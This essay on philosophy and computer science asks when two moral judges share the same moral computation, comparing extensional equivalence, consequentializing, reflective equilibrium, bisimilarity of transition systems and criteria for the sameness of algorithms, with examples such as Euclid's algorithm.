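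In 1982 Elliott Sober tried to break the deadlock with an imaginary machine that sorts pieces of wire using two detectors. The first lets through only closed figures with straight sides, and the second lets through only wire with three angles. A wire triangle comes out. Sober thought it came out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it was one with three sides, since nothing in the machine responds to the number of sides. If the two properties have different effects, they are different properties.

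Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, argues that this argument fails. The last detector responds only to whether the wire has three angles. A wire bent into an open figure with four sides also has three angles, so it would get through that detector too. Two separate facts therefore cause the machine to release the triangle: it is a closed straight-sided figure, and it has three angles. We need not suppose that a single property combining the two is the cause. The machine does show that having three angles differs from having three sides, but nobody denied that, because open figures can have one without the other.

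Examples about "ought" divide philosophers in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hyperintensionality suggests that you may be obliged to call your sister without being obliged to call your sister and be identical with yourself, though you cannot do one without the other. Timothy Williamson distrusts such intuitions because people also have them about synonyms. "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" sounds better than the same sentence with "vixen" and "female fox" swapped, though both mean the same thing. He concludes that the intuitions reflect the psychology of explanation, and critics have replied that he gets the psychology wrong.

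We can answer the question about moral computations without settling this dispute. Ada and Ben are like two machines that have the same two detectors in a row, but in opposite orders. They work differently even if there is only one property for them to detect, just as mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms even though there is only one way for a list of numbers to be in order. Jackson could be right that extensional equivalence is enough for two people to be talking about the same thing, even if sharing a computation requires more.

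In their later *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) also ask for more than matching verdicts. They hold that moral words get their meanings from their place in ordinary moral thinking as a whole. This includes verdicts on kinds of act (killing is typically wrong), connections between moral ideas (the best option is always permissible), and links between moral belief and action (someone who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong tends to give it up). If utilitarians could show that their theory fits our considered judgements on all three, Jackson and Pettit write, it would be "game over" for the other theories. A judge who matched everyone's verdicts, but drew no inferences from them and felt no reluctance to do what she called wrong, would fit only the part about verdicts.

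### Turning a duty into a ranking

Moral philosophers have examples of extensional equivalence between whole theories. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome, by some way of ranking outcomes. Many people reject its best-known form, utilitarianism, because it permits killing an innocent person whenever that would produce more happiness overall. In response, some philosophers change the ranking so that consequentialism gives the same verdicts as a theory based on duties, which they call consequentializing the theory. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) describes the method, which is to take whatever the duty-based theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and count it as relevant to how good the outcome is.

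The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example. Abe has made a promise, and by breaking it he could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. According to common morality, he should keep it. A consequentialist who wants the same verdict might begin by ranking outcomes by the number of broken promises. But two promises are broken if Abe keeps his and only one if he breaks it, so he should break it according to this ranking.

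The solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Abe's ranking places every outcome in which he keeps his promise above every outcome in which he breaks it, and counts other people's broken promises only to settle ties. Bert's does the same for Bert's promise. Abe now does best by his own ranking if he keeps his promise. He should therefore keep it under both the revised theory and common morality, but for different reasons. Under common morality the reason is that he made the promise, while under the revised theory it is that the outcome in which he breaks it ranks lower for him.

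A general way to produce such rankings is to rank the outcomes of acts the original theory permits above the outcomes of acts it forbids. For Ada's rule, this puts every forbidden act below doing nothing and every permitted act level with doing nothing. A consequentialist who used that ranking would agree with Ada on all 50 cases.

Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) quotes Jamie Dreier's claim that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent", meaning a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. One of the two main doubts about this claim comes from an example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest does not take the largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one, so those two must rank equally. Offered only the medium and the small slice, she may take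 only the small one, so it must rank higher. No single ranking of the slices fits both cases. Campbell Brown raises the other doubt, which is that some theories allow moral dilemmas in which everything a person can do is wrong, but a ranking normally puts something at the top. Dreier replies that such theories are implausible. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* instead describes at least five ways to build consequentialist versions of them.

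More provocatively, Dreier thinks that if the procedure succeeds and two theories give the same verdicts in every possible world, they are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. If so, nothing important separates Abe's two explanations. Portmore disagrees. He thinks a moral theory is supposed to explain what makes acts right, so two theories can agree about which acts are right and still be different.

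The ease of the procedure counts in Portmore's favour, because it can fit many different explanations of rightness to the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to turn utilitarianism into a religious theory by saying that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most happiness. We could also say that acts are right because they show respect for humanity, and that the acts that show it are the ones that produce the most happiness. All three theories give the same verdicts. If that made them one theory, a believer and an atheist could hold the same moral theory while disagreeing about whether God has anything to do with right and wrong. Dreier can accept this and say that they disagree about God and not about morality, but that is hard to believe when the believer thinks God's will is what makes an act right.

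### Separating verdicts from reasons

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) shows how to write down what Portmore thinks is missing. It describes a moral theory at two levels. The upper level contains only verdicts. For each choice situation K, a rightness function R picks out the set R(K) of permissible options. Two theories are extensionally equivalent if they have the same rightness function.

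The level below contains the reasons, in two parts. One is a list N(K) of the properties that matter in situation K. The other is a weighing relation, written ⊵, which tells us when one set of properties is at least as weighty as another. Write N(x, K) for the properties on the list that option x actually has. An option is permissible if its set is at least as weighty as that of every available option y:

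R(K) = {x : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available y}

This solves the problem of the cake. The only property that matters is being the largest slice on offer, and it is better for a slice to lack that property than to have it. With three slices available, the medium and small slices both lack it, so the guest may take either. With only those two available, the medium slice is the largest, so the guest may take only the small one. Whether a slice is the largest depends on which other slices are available, and a ranking of the slices by themselves cannot take account of that.

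Ada's rule also fits the scheme. Two properties count against an act: harming people without saving more than it harms, and using harm as a means. Doing nothing has neither property, and if an act is permissible only when it also has neither, the formula gives Ada's verdict on all 50 cases. But many other lists of properties and ways of weighing them produce the same verdicts. For example, the only property that matters might be failing to appear among the ten approved entries in Dot's table. This is what Dietrich and List mean when they say that verdicts underdetermine a moral theory. They warn against properties as artificial as "being option x in situation K", which would let anyone reproduce any set of verdicts without explaining them. Dot's table comes close to using such a property.

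The scheme distinguishes Ada from Dot but not from Ben. Ada and Ben treat the same two properties as relevant and give them the same weight. They differ only in the order in which they check them, which the scheme does not record. The scheme therefore provides a standard between sameness of verdicts and sameness of procedure, which may be close to what people mean when they say two friends share moral principles.

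Whether this standard matters depends on a disagreement about science. Two scientific theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently. Instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for prediction, think it matters little which one we choose, while realists think at most one can be true. Dietrich and List compare Dreier to the instrumentalists. They claim only that anyone who thinks moral reasons are important should want a theory to include them. This won't persuade someone who doubts that reasons add anything to a complete set of verdicts. But it does show that we can state the extra content precisely, which answers the suspicion that equivalent theories don't differ in any definite way.

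### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains a well-known example of someone who does the right thing for the wrong reason. A shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price, even a child who would not notice being cheated. He does so because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth.

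This looks like an argument against judging by verdicts alone. The usual reply is that moral worth concerns the agent and not the content of morality, so whether the shopkeeper deserves credit is a separate question from whether overcharging a child is wrong. He may agree completely with an honest rival about what is wrong and differ only in why he obeys, in which case the two share a moral computation.

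We can change the story so that it does bear on verdicts. Suppose the shopkeeper works out what he "ought" to do by calculating his profit. His verdicts match the honest man's as long as honesty pays, but they would differ in any possible case where he could profit by cheating a stranger without risk. He is like Cal, whose agreement with Ada depended on the cases they happened to meet. Much of our unease about the shopkeeper comes from expecting that he would cheat if he could get away with it, and extensional equivalence already rules out that difference.

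To challenge extensional equivalence, the example needs someone who would not differ from the honest man in any possible case, yet has no grasp of why cheating is wrong. Dot comes closer than the shopkeeper. The reply about moral worth applies to her too. We may not want to praise her for her verdicts, but that does not show that she has got anything wrong about what is permissible.

### Varying the case and varying the judge

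Extensional equivalence depends on what judges would say, even in situations that may never arise, but it varies only the case and keeps the judge the same. We can also vary the judge while keeping the case fixed. Yudkowsky's two calculators show the difference. One computes a sum, and the other computes what it will itself display. Suppose both display the correct sum for every pair of numbers, until a fault makes both show 6 for 2 + 3.

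| Condition and keys pressed | Both display | Correct answer to "What is the sum?" | Correct answer to "What will I display?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Working, 4 + 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Faulty, 2 + 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

While both calculators are working, they give the same output for any numbers entered, so they are extensionally equivalent. But they differ in what counts as an error. When the fault makes both show 6, that is a mistake for the calculator meant to give the sum and correct for the one meant to report its own display. A list of their outputs, however long, does not contain this difference.

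*Morality as Fixed Computation* applies this to people, who would turn down an offer to make them strongly want something easy to get. One reader objected in the comments that people do change their own desires, for example when they study ascetic philosophies to live simply. Another replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means to something else, and keep their deeper values.

A defender of extensional equivalence can point out that "Should I accept the offer to change what I want?" is itself a possible case, and that people whose judgments answer different questions might disagree about it. If the cases include decisions about altering the judge, some of these differences will appear in the verdicts, but others may not. Someone whose only question is "What will I decide?" could refuse the offer, and the refusal would be correct by that standard because it was the decision.

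Varying the judge also reveals a difference between Ada and Ben. Suppose both are so tired that they stop after their first test. Ada only counts, so she judges as Cal does and permits 20 of the 50 cases. Ben only checks whether the harm is a means, so he permits all 25 cases in which it is a side effect. They agreed on every case when rested, but now they disagree on 25 of the 50. This matters to anyone who relies on them when they are tired. It is weaker evidence that they have different moralities, since we can treat a verdict that comes from exhaustion as a performance error.

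A judge can change without malfunctioning. In the comments, Yudkowsky accepts learning a new fact as a proper way for someone's moral views to change and rejects being given a drug, adding that these classifications are themselves moral judgements. The believer from earlier thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. An atheist who thinks that the greatest happiness is itself what makes acts right gives the same verdict on every act. Then both hear an argument that convinces them that God does not exist. The believer has lost the reason for every verdict, while the atheist has no reason to change any. Neither has malfunctioned, and their earlier verdicts, even on every possible act, gave no sign that they would respond differently.

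## What if moral judgement is an exchange of arguments and not a single answer?

The believer and the atheist agreed about every act until both heard an argument against the existence of God. A function takes in a case and returns a verdict, with no step in between where an argument could change the result. People making a moral judgement usually hear a case, react, listen to an objection and offer a reason of their own, and they quite often finish with a different verdict from the one they started with.

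People also revise their standards. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a method that appeals to many philosophers. A person starts with some views on a subject and tries to systematise them with a few principles. Where the views and principles clash, the person adjusts either or both, going back and forth until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes John Rawls, who named the method, as saying that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from particular situations up to first principles. The views a person gives up can therefore include first principles.

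Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, describes someone who believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that nobody may push the stranger in the footbridge case. This person then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. The principle supports the verdicts about the judge and the footbridge but contradicts the verdict about diverting the trolley. The person can give up that verdict or look for a different principle. In the computer model Freivogel uses, the person keeps the principle and concludes that diverting the trolley is wrong.

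A defender of functions can reply by enlarging the input. If the function takes in the case and everything the judge has heard so far, it can return one verdict before an argument and another after it. This works only if each conversation leads to exactly one response, and some of the most interesting differences between judges involve a judge who might respond to the same conversation in more than one way.

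### States and moves

Computer scientists have a theory of systems that keep responding to their surroundings and may never deliver a final answer. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, gives communication protocols, falling dominoes and chess players as examples. The usual representation of such a system is a labelled transition system, which consists of states and labelled moves between them. The notation p –a→ q means that the system can move from state p to state q by performing action a.

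A state may allow several different actions. It may also allow two moves with the same label that lead to different states, and the definition does not specify what decides between them. A system is deterministic if no state allows two such moves, so any sequence of actions leads to only one state.

A trace is a sequence of actions that a system can perform from its starting state, including sequences that stop partway. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. Two people are trace equivalent in how they argue if each could have any dialogue the other could have.

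Bisimilarity asks for more. A relation B between states is a bisimulation if, whenever B pairs p with q:

- for every move p –a→ p′ there is a move q –a→ q′ such that B pairs p′ with q′;
- for every move q –a→ q′ there is a move p –a→ p′ such that B pairs p′ with q′.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states. We can picture the definition as a game. A challenger makes a move in either system, and a defender must answer with a move that has the same label in the other. They continue from the two new states, and the challenger may switch systems at any turn. The systems are bisimilar if the defender can keep answering however long the game goes on.

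### Two vending machines

The standard illustration is a pair of vending machines that sell tea and coffee for one euro. The teaching notes *Equivalences of concurrent programs* set it as an exercise. In the notation, a dot means "followed by" and a plus sign means "or":

- the early machine is euro.tea + euro.coffee;
- the late machine is euro.(tea + coffee).

When a customer inserts a coin, the early machine moves either to a state that offers only tea or to one that offers only coffee, and the customer cannot choose which. The late machine moves to a single state that offers both.

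Each machine has four traces: the empty one, euro, euro–tea and euro–coffee. They are therefore trace equivalent. But they are not bisimilar, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that some bisimulation pairs the two starting states.
2. The early machine can accept a euro and move to the state that offers only tea.
3. The late machine has just one move labelled "euro", which leads to the state that offers both drinks. The bisimulation must therefore pair the tea-only state with that one.
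4. The state that offers both drinks has a move labelled "coffee". The tea-only state has none, so it cannot match this move, and the supposed bisimulation does not exist.

You couldn't tell the machines apart from a sales record, because both sell tea to some people and coffee to others. A customer who wants coffee would quickly notice the difference, because the early machine sometimes takes the euro and then offers only tea, while the late one always supplies coffee.

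### Two advisers

Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to a job interview, and on the way you see a stranger cut off by the tide. You ring an adviser. You could argue further that your friend has no other way to get to the interview, or that nobody else is near enough to help the stranger.

When Eve hears about the conflict, she stays open to both your friend's need and the stranger's. She tells you to keep your promise if you stress your friend's need, and to attempt the rescue if you stress the stranger's, and the need you stress becomes her reason. Finn gives the same advice for the same reasons, but he silently decides which need he will heed as soon as he hears about the conflict. Some days he chooses your friend's and other days the stranger's, and you can't tell which from his voice.

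- Eve is conflict.(friend.keep + stranger.rescue).
- Finn is conflict.friend.keep + conflict.stranger.rescue.

Here "friend" and "stranger" each mean that you press that reason and the adviser takes it up. You could have the same dialogues with Eve as with Finn. But Finn can reach a state in which he will take up only your friend's need, and Eve has no such state, so the argument about the vending machines applies again. The example works only if Finn sometimes settles one way and sometimes the other. If he always settled on your friend's need, he would never advise a rescue, and trace equivalence would be enough to distinguish him from Eve.

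The contrast between Eve and Finn is a little artificial. If you press the stranger's need on a day when Finn has settled on your friend's, he will presumably shrug or change the subject. Eve could never respond that way, so trace equivalence would separate the two if the transcript included the shrug. The difference between them is therefore observable in what Finn fails to respond to, and it is missing from the transcript only if we leave refusals out.

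The difference also seems to matter morally. Someone who argues with Eve always has a chance of persuading her, but an argument put to Finn may come too late to persuade him. Most people would say that Finn had stopped listening. If sharing a moral computation includes being open to the same reasons at the same point in a conversation, Eve and Finn do not share one.

### Putting the difference into words

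Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner found a precise link between bisimilarity and what we can say about a system in a very small language. The language has a sentence that is always true, the words "and" and "not", and a way to say that a system can perform some action and then be in a state where a further sentence is true. For example, "can hear the conflict and then be unable to take up the stranger's need" is a sentence in this language that is true of Finn and false of Eve.

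The Hennessy–Milner theorem states that two systems are bisimilar exactly when the same sentences of the language are true of both, provided that any given sequence of actions leads to only finitely many states. If Bob and Sally meet this condition but are not bisimilar, some finite sentence is true of one and false of the other, though it may be long and may never be found. Traces correspond to a much weaker language, which has no "and" or "not" and can express only that a certain sequence of actions is possible.

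The restriction to finitely many states is necessary. Suppose one adviser privately picks a number, as large as she likes, and ends the conversation after that many objections. A second adviser does the same, but sometimes he picks no number and will listen forever. Any finite sentence in the language describes only a fixed number of steps, and the two advisers match up to that depth. They are still not bisimilar, because only the second can have an endless conversation.

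### What lies between the two standards

Trace equivalence and bisimilarity are two ends of a scale. Van Glabbeek surveyed the literature and collected eleven ways of comparing systems, nine of them between these two. In the later version of *The Linear Time*, he counts fifteen for systems that have finitely many possible moves in each state.

Most of them correspond to what an observer can do. Van Glabbeek imagines each system as a black box with a display that shows the current action. Some boxes also have switches that let the observer block actions and find out what the system refuses to do. Others have lamps that show every action the system is ready for. With a duplicator, the observer can copy the box partway through a run and test each copy separately.

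Two more advisers, Gus and Hal, show how these powers differ. Suppose you now explain the conflict first and the details afterwards, before you press either reason. Finn still settles the matter when he hears about the conflict. Gus is sometimes as settled as Finn and sometimes as open as Eve. Hal stays open until he hears the details, then decides.

| What the observer can do | Finn and Eve | Finn and Gus | Finn and Hal |
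|---|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts of what the adviser takes up | same | same | same |
| Also see which reasons the adviser refuses | different | same | same |
| Also see every reason the adviser is open to | different | different | same |
| Also copy the adviser partway and question each copy | different | different | different |

An observer cannot tell Finn from Gus by what they refuse, because Finn might have refused anything that Gus refuses on a given day. They differ only in that Gus is sometimes open to both reasons at once. To tell Finn from Hal, the observer has to copy them after the conflict comes up but before the details do. The copies of Hal may settle in different ways, but the copies of Finn will all agree because Finn had settled before the copying.

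Bisimilarity requires a still more powerful observer, who can be certain of having seen everything a system might do. Van Glabbeek reports that Milner imagined the weather determining which move a system makes when several have the same label. There are only finitely many kinds of weather, and the observer controls which one occurs. For Finn, the weather might be how well he slept. *Branching Time and Abstraction* acknowledges the main criticism of bisimilarity, which is that it draws distinctions no ordinary observer could test. Van Glabbeek adds that an observer who controlled the weather could learn more than bisimilarity records, such as which weather leads to which move.

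The defence of bisimilarity is that it does not depend on guessing what observers can do. If two systems are bisimilar, no weaker observer can tell them apart, and the result still holds if somebody later invents a better test. This is a good reason for an engineer to prefer it, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know whether Bob and Sally share a morality, since nobody can copy Bob halfway through an argument. Van Glabbeek says that process theory should work out which standard suits which use, rather than look for the "true" one. For arguing with people, the second row of the table seems to matter most, because it covers whether someone will listen to a reason. Finn and Hal differ in whether they make up their minds on hearing about the conflict or a moment later, but that matters much less if nothing anyone could have said in between would have made a difference.

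### Judges who respond in only one way

For deterministic systems, all the equivalences on the scale coincide, because David Park proved that two deterministic systems with the same traces are also bisimilar. We can pair two states whenever the same sequences of actions are possible from each. If the system in one state performs action a, the system in the other can do so too, and each can move to only one state. Any sequence that is possible after a in one system is then possible after a in the other, so the new states also form a pair and the defender in the game can always answer.

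Both systems have to be deterministic. Eve is and Finn isn't, so they can have the same traces and still differ. But the comparison is much easier even if only one system is deterministic. Van Glabbeek proves that a system is bisimilar to a deterministic one if it has no trace that the deterministic one lacks and never refuses a single action where the deterministic one would accept it. To show that somebody is bisimilar to Eve, an examiner therefore needs only transcripts and refusals, not the duplicator or the weather.

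If moral judges are deterministic, bisimilarity adds nothing to trace equivalence. The gain over the previous standards then comes from comparing whole conversations and not just verdicts, and it is considerable. Trace equivalence separates Mary, who would give up her egoism in response to certain arguments, from the woman whom no argument would move, because their possible conversations differ.

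It can also separate Ada from Ben. If an examiner only presents cases and records verdicts, Ada, Ben and Dot are bisimilar. If the examiner can also ask "Why?", Ada and Ben will give different answers in the 15 cases that fail both tests, provided they report their grounds correctly. Dot will be unable to answer because her table has no column for reasons.

Whether real people are deterministic depends partly on how much the description includes. Finn might heed your friend's need when he has slept well and the stranger's when he has not. If we count "slept well" and "slept badly" as visible actions, Finn becomes deterministic. His traces then differ from those of Eve, who may take up either reason whether she slept well or badly. Some of the difference between trace equivalence and bisimilarity therefore comes from causes that the description leaves out.

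### Bob and the order of the arguments

Comparing whole conversations is difficult if different arguments can lead the same person to different conclusions. In the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader suggested that a slip differs from a real difference in morality because a person who has miscalculated can be shown the mistake and will then calculate correctly. Chappell replied that this assumes all corrections lead to the same conclusion. Suppose instead that people could correct Bob in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would then hold whatever else he heard. Chappell asked which conclusion was the true output of Bob's original morality, and thought that on Yudkowsky's account there could be no fact of the matter. He suspected that such cases are very common, in which case there may be no facts about what anybody's morality is.

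In a more definite version of the example, Bob hears two arguments about abortion. One is that abortion ends a life that would have been much like his own. The other is that nobody has to lend their body to keep someone else alive. Whichever he hears first convinces him, and from then on he treats the other as an excuse. He will always think abortion wrong if he hears about the lost life first, and permissible if he hears about the body first. Bob is deterministic, but his conclusion still depends on the path because the order of the arguments varies, so Park's theorem doesn't remove the problem.

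Philosophers have raised the same worry about reflective equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that the method has no rule for what to do when a principle clashes with an intuition. A person might ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or tolerate a looser fit between the principle and the case. They imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start from the same place and consider the same cases. At the first clash, one ignores his intuition and the other changes his principle. Both have applied the method correctly, but they may reach different conclusions. Unlike Bob, they have heard everything in the same order, so the difference comes from choices that the method leaves open, as it does with Finn.

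Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of agents who worked through cases one at a time, without talking to each other. They designed the model so that each agent would reach an equilibrium, but the agents still tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared intuitions, starting principles or ways of handling a clash. Since real people face more obstacles, Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that people who reach a shared equilibrium probably do so partly by talking to each other.

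Freivogel reaches a more hopeful result with a different model, in which each agent can see all the sentences and arguments from the start. The agent repeatedly adjusts its principles and verdicts to improve a score based on how well the principles account for the verdicts (weighted 0.55), how systematic the principles are (0.35), and how close the verdicts stay to the starting ones (0.10). When two adjustments score equally well, the process branches, and the program can follow every branch, so the same starting point can lead to more than one outcome. But the process increases agreement between agents who start from different views, and Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium allows several justified outcomes, though not every outcome.

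These results come from small artificial worlds (Freivogel's have seven sentences and their negations), so we can't use them to estimate how often real people are like Bob. But they do give us reason to doubt that careful reasoning must have only one possible outcome.

### Could the whole tree be Bob's morality?

A natural reply to Chappell is to stop looking for a single conclusion. Yudkowsky had already described a person's question as a starting state that includes the rules for its own change. On this view, Bob's morality is the whole branching structure of arguments he could hear, in every order, with his response to each. That structure is as definite as any list of verdicts, even if half its branches end in "wrong" and half in "permissible". Two people share a morality if their structures are bisimilar. This account gives the right result for Mary, and Bob still has a morality even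 if his verdict depends on the order in which he hears the arguments.

It does leave Bob without an answer, because he wants to know whether abortion is wrong and "on some branches" doesn't tell him. He could say that an act is wrong only if every branch condemns it. Torturing someone for fun would probably still be wrong, while abortion would have no settled status. Some people would find this quite plausible. How much of morality would survive this rule depends on how often the branches disagree, and Chappell was pessimistic about that.

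Chappell had another worry, which is harder to answer this way. If Bob's morality is whatever he would come to accept, it seems impossible for him to be stubbornly wrong. Suppose a clever but bad argument leaves Bob with contradictory beliefs that nothing will dislodge. The tree contains that branch like any other, and nothing in a transition system marks a move as a mistake. We could remove the branches that begin with a fallacy or a drug, but the rule for choosing them would be an addition to the tree, and two people with identical trees might use different rules.

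It also matters which part of the tree two people have to share. The Bob who heard about the lost life first and the Bob who heard about the body first are not in bisimilar states now, since they will reply differently to the same remark. If sharing a morality requires bisimilar present states, then Bob acquires a new morality every time an argument permanently changes him. If it requires only a common starting point, the two Bobs share a morality even though neither could ever say anything to change the other's mind. The stricter reading seems better for finding out whether two people have anything to gain from arguing. But it implies that two people can start with the same morality and end up with different ones just by hearing the same arguments in a different order.

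Exact bisimilarity would also be rare. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and one unmatched response in any of those orders is enough to rule it out. Applying this standard to real people will require an approximate version.

So the tree describes reasonably well what two people have in common when they share a morality, including their readiness to change their minds. But it is a poor account of what makes a verdict correct, because it lists the conclusions Bob would reach without giving him a way to choose among them.

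### The list of conversations

Bisimilarity compares in detail what systems can do next, but not how they do it. Even some differences in the pattern of moves don't count. A system with two separate ways to perform the same action, each leading to equivalent states, is bisimilar to a system with just one. Van Glabbeek describes a finer standard, tree equivalence, that is meant to count the two ways separately, but says that nobody knows of a plausible test that would reveal the difference.

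*Topics in Concurrency* (Winskel, 2019) defines weak bisimulation, which ignores even more. It allows any number of silent internal steps before and after each visible one, so an adviser who thinks for an hour can match one who replies at once. Finn still doesn't match Eve, because his silent step rules out one of the reasons. A silent step that leaves every option open wouldn't affect the match.

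Block's conversation machine shows how much mechanism bisimilarity leaves out. A programmer could build one from a list of all Eve's possible dialogues. If the machine searches the list again after each remark, it can follow whichever reason you press, and it is bisimilar to Eve. If it instead picks one complete dialogue when it hears about the conflict and sticks to it, it is bisimilar to Finn. Bisimilarity therefore distinguishes the two machines from each other, but not the first from Eve or the second from Finn, even though both machines only look up their replies.

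## When do two programs carry out the same algorithm?

Even bisimilar systems, such as Eve and a machine that looks up all her replies, can work in very different ways. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs a standard for when two procedures are the same. Computing the same function isn't enough, because mergesort and quicksort both sort lists but are different algorithms. Requiring identical program text is too strict, because adding a comment to a program would then produce a new algorithm.

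As part of a panel discussion on the future of logic, the logician Richard Shore asked for a precise relation under which two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm, while other programs that compute the same function express different ones. He called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass and colleagues agree and argue that no such relation exists.

The relation Shore wanted would sort all programs into separate groups, one for each algorithm. It therefore has to be transitive, meaning that if program A is equivalent to B, and B is equivalent to C, then A must be equivalent to C. Blass and colleagues strengthen their case against such a relation by considering only programs that work step by step, use no randomness and don't interact with anything while they run. If no relation works for these programs, none will work for a wider class that includes them.

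### Euclid's algorithm, several times over

Their main example is more than two thousand years old. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers exactly, and it comes in several versions:

- by division, which replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, until there is no remainder;
- by subtraction, which takes the smaller number away from the larger until the two are equal;
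- by nearest multiple, which replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller, until that distance is zero.

All three find that the largest common divisor of 44 and 12 is 4, but they get there differently.

| Version | Pairs of numbers along the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 44, 12 → 12, 8 → 8, 4 | 4 |
| Subtraction | 44, 12 → 32, 12 → 20, 12 → 12, 8 → 8, 4 → 4, 4 | 4 |
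| Nearest multiple | 44, 12 → 12, 4 | 4 |

There are good reasons to call the division and subtraction versions different algorithms. Subtraction takes more steps, and a child who has not learned to divide can carry it out. But most mathematicians call both of them Euclid's algorithm. They usually give the division version when asked what Euclid's algorithm is, although Euclid described subtraction. They also use the name for the nearest-multiple version, which in this example shares only the starting numbers and the answer with the division version, and for a procedure for polynomials that doesn't work on whole numbers.

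Blass and colleagues then describe a procedure that leaves the two original numbers unchanged and keeps a third number. Whenever the third number fails to divide one of the originals, the procedure replaces it with the remainder. For 44 and 12, the third number starts at 12, then becomes 8, then 4. They think this procedure uses a different idea from Euclid's, but they don't guarantee that everybody will agree or that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

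Translating every program into the language of a very simple machine and comparing the results would not settle such disputes, because the choice of machine can decide the answer in advance. On a Turing machine that writes the number 5 as five strokes, for example, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions would become the same program.

### What happens within a step

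Blass and colleagues use abstract state machines, a notation invented by Gurevich that can describe a procedure at any level of detail. A single step can be as small as moving one symbol or as large as a whole division. Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from each state to the next.

Behavioural equivalence is usually too strict to be what Shore wanted. It separates the division version of Euclid's algorithm from the subtraction version, and even separates two programs that differ only in the name of a variable. In another respect it is very lenient, because it ignores everything that happens within a step. Suppose a program has to reach a result that depends on 63 yes-or-no facts, arranged in a tree with six levels. It looks up the top fact first, and each answer determines which of two facts to look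 up on the next level, so it needs only six of the 63. A second program looks up all 63 facts and finds the matching row in a table with 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) rows. If each program does all its work in one step, the two are behaviourally equivalent.

Blass and colleagues accept this result. They say that if the amount of work matters, the description should include it, for example by making each program keep a record of the facts it has looked up. The two programs then pass through different states and are no longer equivalent. This is a reasonable reply, but somebody then has to decide which details matter before applying behavioural equivalence.

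### Purposes and small changes

Which details matter depends on what people want from an algorithm. Suppose one program translates a long document and another summarises the translation. We could store the whole translation and then summarise it, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. We could also store nothing and run the translator again from the start each time the summariser needs another character, which saves memory but takes far longer. Blass and colleagues describe two programs related in this way. An engineer with a tiny device would call them different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might call the difference a detail of implementation. A mathematician who wants to use Euclid's algorithm in a proof cares about neither speed nor memory. The proof relies on some measure of size by which the remainder is always smaller than the divisor, and such a measure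 exists for polynomials as well as whole numbers.

This suggests fixing both a purpose and a person, so that two programs are the same if that person regards them as the same for that purpose. Blass and colleagues argue that even this relation may not be transitive. The two programs for the tree of 63 facts, with their records of what they looked up, can be connected by a series of others. Program k looks up the first k facts all at once, uses a table with 2ᵏ rows to find out how far down the tree they lead, and looks up the rest one at a time. Program 1 is the one that needs only six facts, and program 63 is the one with the enormous table. Programs 30 and 31 seem to differ only in minor bookkeeping, as do any other two neighbours in the series. If each program is the same algorithm as the next and sameness is transitive, the first program is the same algorithm as the last.

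Blass found another example while marking exams. To put the papers in alphabetical order, he divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting each paper in its place, and then merges the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if every stack contains one paper, and insertion sort, usually regarded as a different algorithm, if a single stack contains them all. Making the stacks slightly larger never seems to change the algorithm, but enough of these changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

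Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. The series of programs shows that ordinary judgements of sameness are vague in a way that no precise relation can match. It doesn't show that mergesort and insertion sort are the same, or that talk of algorithms is confused, just as the original puzzle doesn't convince most people that there are no heaps. We can still draw a line in the series, but we have to choose where.

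### Two precise definitions

Yanofsky defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it, much as the fraction 3/5 is the set of all pairs, such as 6/10 and 3000/5000, that stand for the same ratio. He lists changes that leave a program essentially the same. For instance, two unrelated processes can run in one loop or in separate loops, and a program can run one round of a loop outside it. He counts two programs as expressing the same algorithm if such changes can turn one into the other.

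The definition covers only programs for primitive recursive functions, which are built up from very simple operations using loops whose length is fixed before they start. This leaves out any program that searches without a limit until it finds something. Some of the rules are also open to dispute. If a program performs a long calculation and then replaces the result with zero, Yanofsky counts it as essentially the same as a program that skips the calculation. Someone who cares about running time might disagree. Yanofsky says that others could add or remove rules.

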